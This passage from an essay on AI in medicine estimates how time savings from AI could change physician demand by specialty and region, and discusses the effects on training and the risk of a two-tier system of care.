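$$N = \frac{Vt}{H}.$$

If AI cuts the time per visit by a share $s$, the number of physicians needed stays the same only if visits increase by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. A 30% cut, for example, would require 43% more visits, since $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$.

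In primary care, unmet need could account for much of that increase. HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects that in 2038 the United States will have enough primary care physicians to meet 80% of demand, a shortage of 70,610. That implies a supply of about 282,000 physicians and a demand for about 353,000. If visits took 30% less time, about 247,000 physicians could meet the same demand, and the shortage would become a surplus of about 35,000.

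Meeting all the projected demand would raise visits by 25%. Keeping every physician busy would require another 14% increase, which would have to come from people who don't seek care now. There may be enough of them. AMN Healthcare's *The Physician Shortage* cites an estimate that the country would need 202,800 more physicians, across all specialties, if underserved groups had the same access to care as everyone else.

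But clinics may not hire physicians for the extra visits. HRSA projects a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners in 2038, slightly more than the projected shortage of primary care physicians. Preliminary work by the Association of American Medical Colleges suggests that nurse practitioners and physician assistants could fill much of the gap in primary care, but less of the gap in other specialties. If AI makes nurse practitioners better at difficult cases, primary care could grow a great deal without more physicians.

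Endocrinology has no projected physician shortage that AI's time savings could help fill. Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026) reports that the supply of endocrinologists will exceed demand by 9% in 2038. If AI cut the time per visit by 30%, the specialty would need only 64% of those physicians unless visits rose. The table applies the same cut to other specialties, using HRSA projections reported by Advisory Board and in Becker's Physician Leadership's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*.

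| Specialty | Supply in 2038 as a share of demand | With 30% less time per visit | Extra visits needed to keep everyone busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular surgery | 66% | 94% | None |
| Family medicine | 76% | 109% | 9% |
| Cardiology | 85% | 121% | 21% |
| Nephrology | 85% | 121% | 21% |
| Endocrinology | 109% | 156% | 56% |
| Emergency medicine | 116% | 166% | 66% |

AI won't save the same share of time in every specialty, and projections of the physician shortage are uncertain. HRSA's earlier forecast, quoted in *The National Physician Shortage*, was a total shortage of 187,130 physicians in 2037. Its latest forecast is a shortage of 141,160 in 2038. The AAMC expects a shortage of between 13,500 and 86,000 by 2036.

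The calculation also assumes that a physician takes part in every visit. If AI alone handled a quarter of visits and cut physicians' time on the rest by 30%, total visits would have to rise by about 90% to keep the same number of physicians busy. The forecast by Emanuel and his co-authors therefore matters more for the number of physicians needed than faster paperwork does.

The number of physicians needed also depends on how quickly AI takes over their work. If AI took over all image reading and nothing else, radiologists who spend 36% of their time on it would need 56% more cases to stay equally busy. At the recent rate of 25% in about seven years, that growth would take about 14 years. If AI took over reading within three years, hospitals would need about 30% fewer radiologists by then. Radiologists who only read scans would lose far more of their work.

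Demand for physicians can also disappear for reasons unrelated to automation. Ariel and Balicer (2026), in *92 million jobs will disappear. Will AI replace doctors?*, recall that the Swiss town of Davos was once full of tuberculosis patients and their doctors. Antibiotics cured the patients, and the sanatoriums became hotels. Yet infectious disease medicine as a whole grew, because AIDS and drug-resistant bacteria brought new patients.

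### Likely roles by specialty

Surgeons and obstetricians will probably keep most of their work until robots can operate safely on their own. AI could take over some of their follow-up visits and give them more time to operate, which would help in vascular surgery, where the projected shortage is largest. Emergency physicians will still have to resuscitate patients, but a hospital might need fewer of them to see patients who walk in with minor problems, since AI did well at triage in the Boston study.

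Specialists who mostly adjust drugs based on laboratory results seem more likely to lose work to AI. An endocrinologist might see fewer people with ordinary diabetes and more with rare hormone disorders, and might audit the AI that manages the rest. The risk can also vary within a specialty. A cardiologist who inserts stents is less at risk than one who manages heart failure, although the same person often does both.

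The future of primary care physicians depends more on the unresolved questions about trust and handovers. If patients follow an AI's advice as readily as a familiar doctor's, a nurse could do most of the remaining work in a routine visit, and the physician would see the patients the AI referred. If they don't, physicians might keep nearly all their patients and spend longer with each. Psychiatrists are in a similar position, because the relationship with the patient is often part of the treatment.

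### Learning judgment without routine cases

In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were worried about medical students and residents losing skills to AI, but only 28% were worried about themselves. This may partly be because physicians overestimate their own ability to keep their skills. But trainees do have more at stake, because they may never acquire the skills that experienced physicians risk losing.

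Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to see when the machine is wrong. Physicians gain some of that understanding from routine cases. Suppose a resident would normally see 200 patients with headaches, two of whom have a dangerous condition. If AI handles the 180 who look routine, she sees the other 20, including both dangerous cases if the AI sorts them correctly. She comes to think that one headache in ten is dangerous when the true figure is one in a hundred, and she never sees what most harmless headaches look like.

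A training program could reserve some routine patients for residents and have them commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. It could also use old cases with known outcomes, which would let a resident work through a hundred headache cases in a week. But old cases don't teach residents to question a frightened patient or notice that someone looks ill. Reserving real patients also costs money. Residents currently do useful work while they learn, but once AI can do that work cheaply, someone will have to pay for the extra time residents take.

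Eric Poon of Duke Health raises the question of which skills physicians should keep for when the technology fails. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said at a conference in New York, as Tanner reports. Residency programs could test whether these skills are declining by having residents work without AI for a few weeks each year and comparing their results with those of earlier classes.

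Deciding how many physicians to train is harder, because training takes about a decade. A student who entered medical school in 2016 and chose radiology would be finishing about now, during a shortage that would be worse if schools had taken Hinton's advice. Training too many physicians wastes money and years of people's lives, but a country can correct that mistake faster than it can replace physicians it never trained. That favors cutting training places only after AI has reduced the need for physicians in actual clinics. Fear of AI could reduce the number of trainees sooner by putting students off. Primary care already struggles to attract students, and 16.4% of family medicine residency places went unfilled in 2026, according to Trilliant Health's *As the Number of Residency Positions Increase in 2026* (2026).

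### Places with few physicians

For some patients, the alternative to AI is no physician at all, or one they must wait months or travel hours to see. HRSA reports that 92 million Americans live in areas short of primary care, and that 7.2% of counties had no primary care physician in 2023. Advisory Board gives projections that physician supply in 2038 will meet 95% of demand in metropolitan areas and 42% elsewhere.

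If an AI system gives the right plan 70% of the time and a physician does so 80% of the time, replacing the physician would make care less accurate. But where patients would otherwise get no care, the AI would do more good than harm unless a wrong plan does, on average, more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right plan does good. Some wrong plans do that much harm, such as reassuring a man who is having a heart attack. A system for patients who have no other care should therefore be especially cautious about emergencies, and it needs somewhere to send patients who have one.

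Combining specialties may be most valuable outside metropolitan areas, where specialists are in shorter supply relative to demand than primary care physicians. HRSA expects primary care physicians there to meet 61% of demand in 2038, compared with 42% for physicians of all kinds. If Mrs. Doyle lived three hours from the nearest nephrologist, a family physician or nurse using an AI that combined expertise in kidney disease, heart disease and diabetes could spare her many of those trips. She would still have to travel for procedures, and for the ultrasound if nobody nearby could perform it.

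Time that AI saves physicians in cities won't automatically go to rural patients. If visits everywhere took 30% less time, physician supply would rise to 136% of demand in metropolitan areas but only 60% elsewhere. The country could have too many physicians overall while much of it still had too few. City physicians could use some of their spare time for video visits with rural patients, but only for care that isn't hands-on.

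### A cheaper tier of care

Care from AI alone could start as a stopgap for people without a physician and become the only care they are offered, creating a two-tier system. A county that buys an AI service may stop trying to recruit a doctor. Public hospitals and insurers for people with low incomes have the most reason to save money, so their patients might lose access to physicians first, while wealthier patients pay to keep theirs.

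Poorer patients would have less choice under this arrangement, whichever kind of care is better. They would also get worse medicine, which is the unfairness people expect, if Wachter is right. If Emanuel is right, wealthier patients would be paying extra for a physician who makes their treatment slightly less accurate, though they might still value the physician's company.

If a state compared AI-only care just with no care, almost any service would pass, and this problem would stay hidden. The state could instead compare the health of the service's patients with that of similar patients who have physicians. It could also publish how many people the AI referred to a physician and how long they waited, because a correct referral to a cardiologist does little for Mrs. Doyle if the nearest one isn't taking patients.
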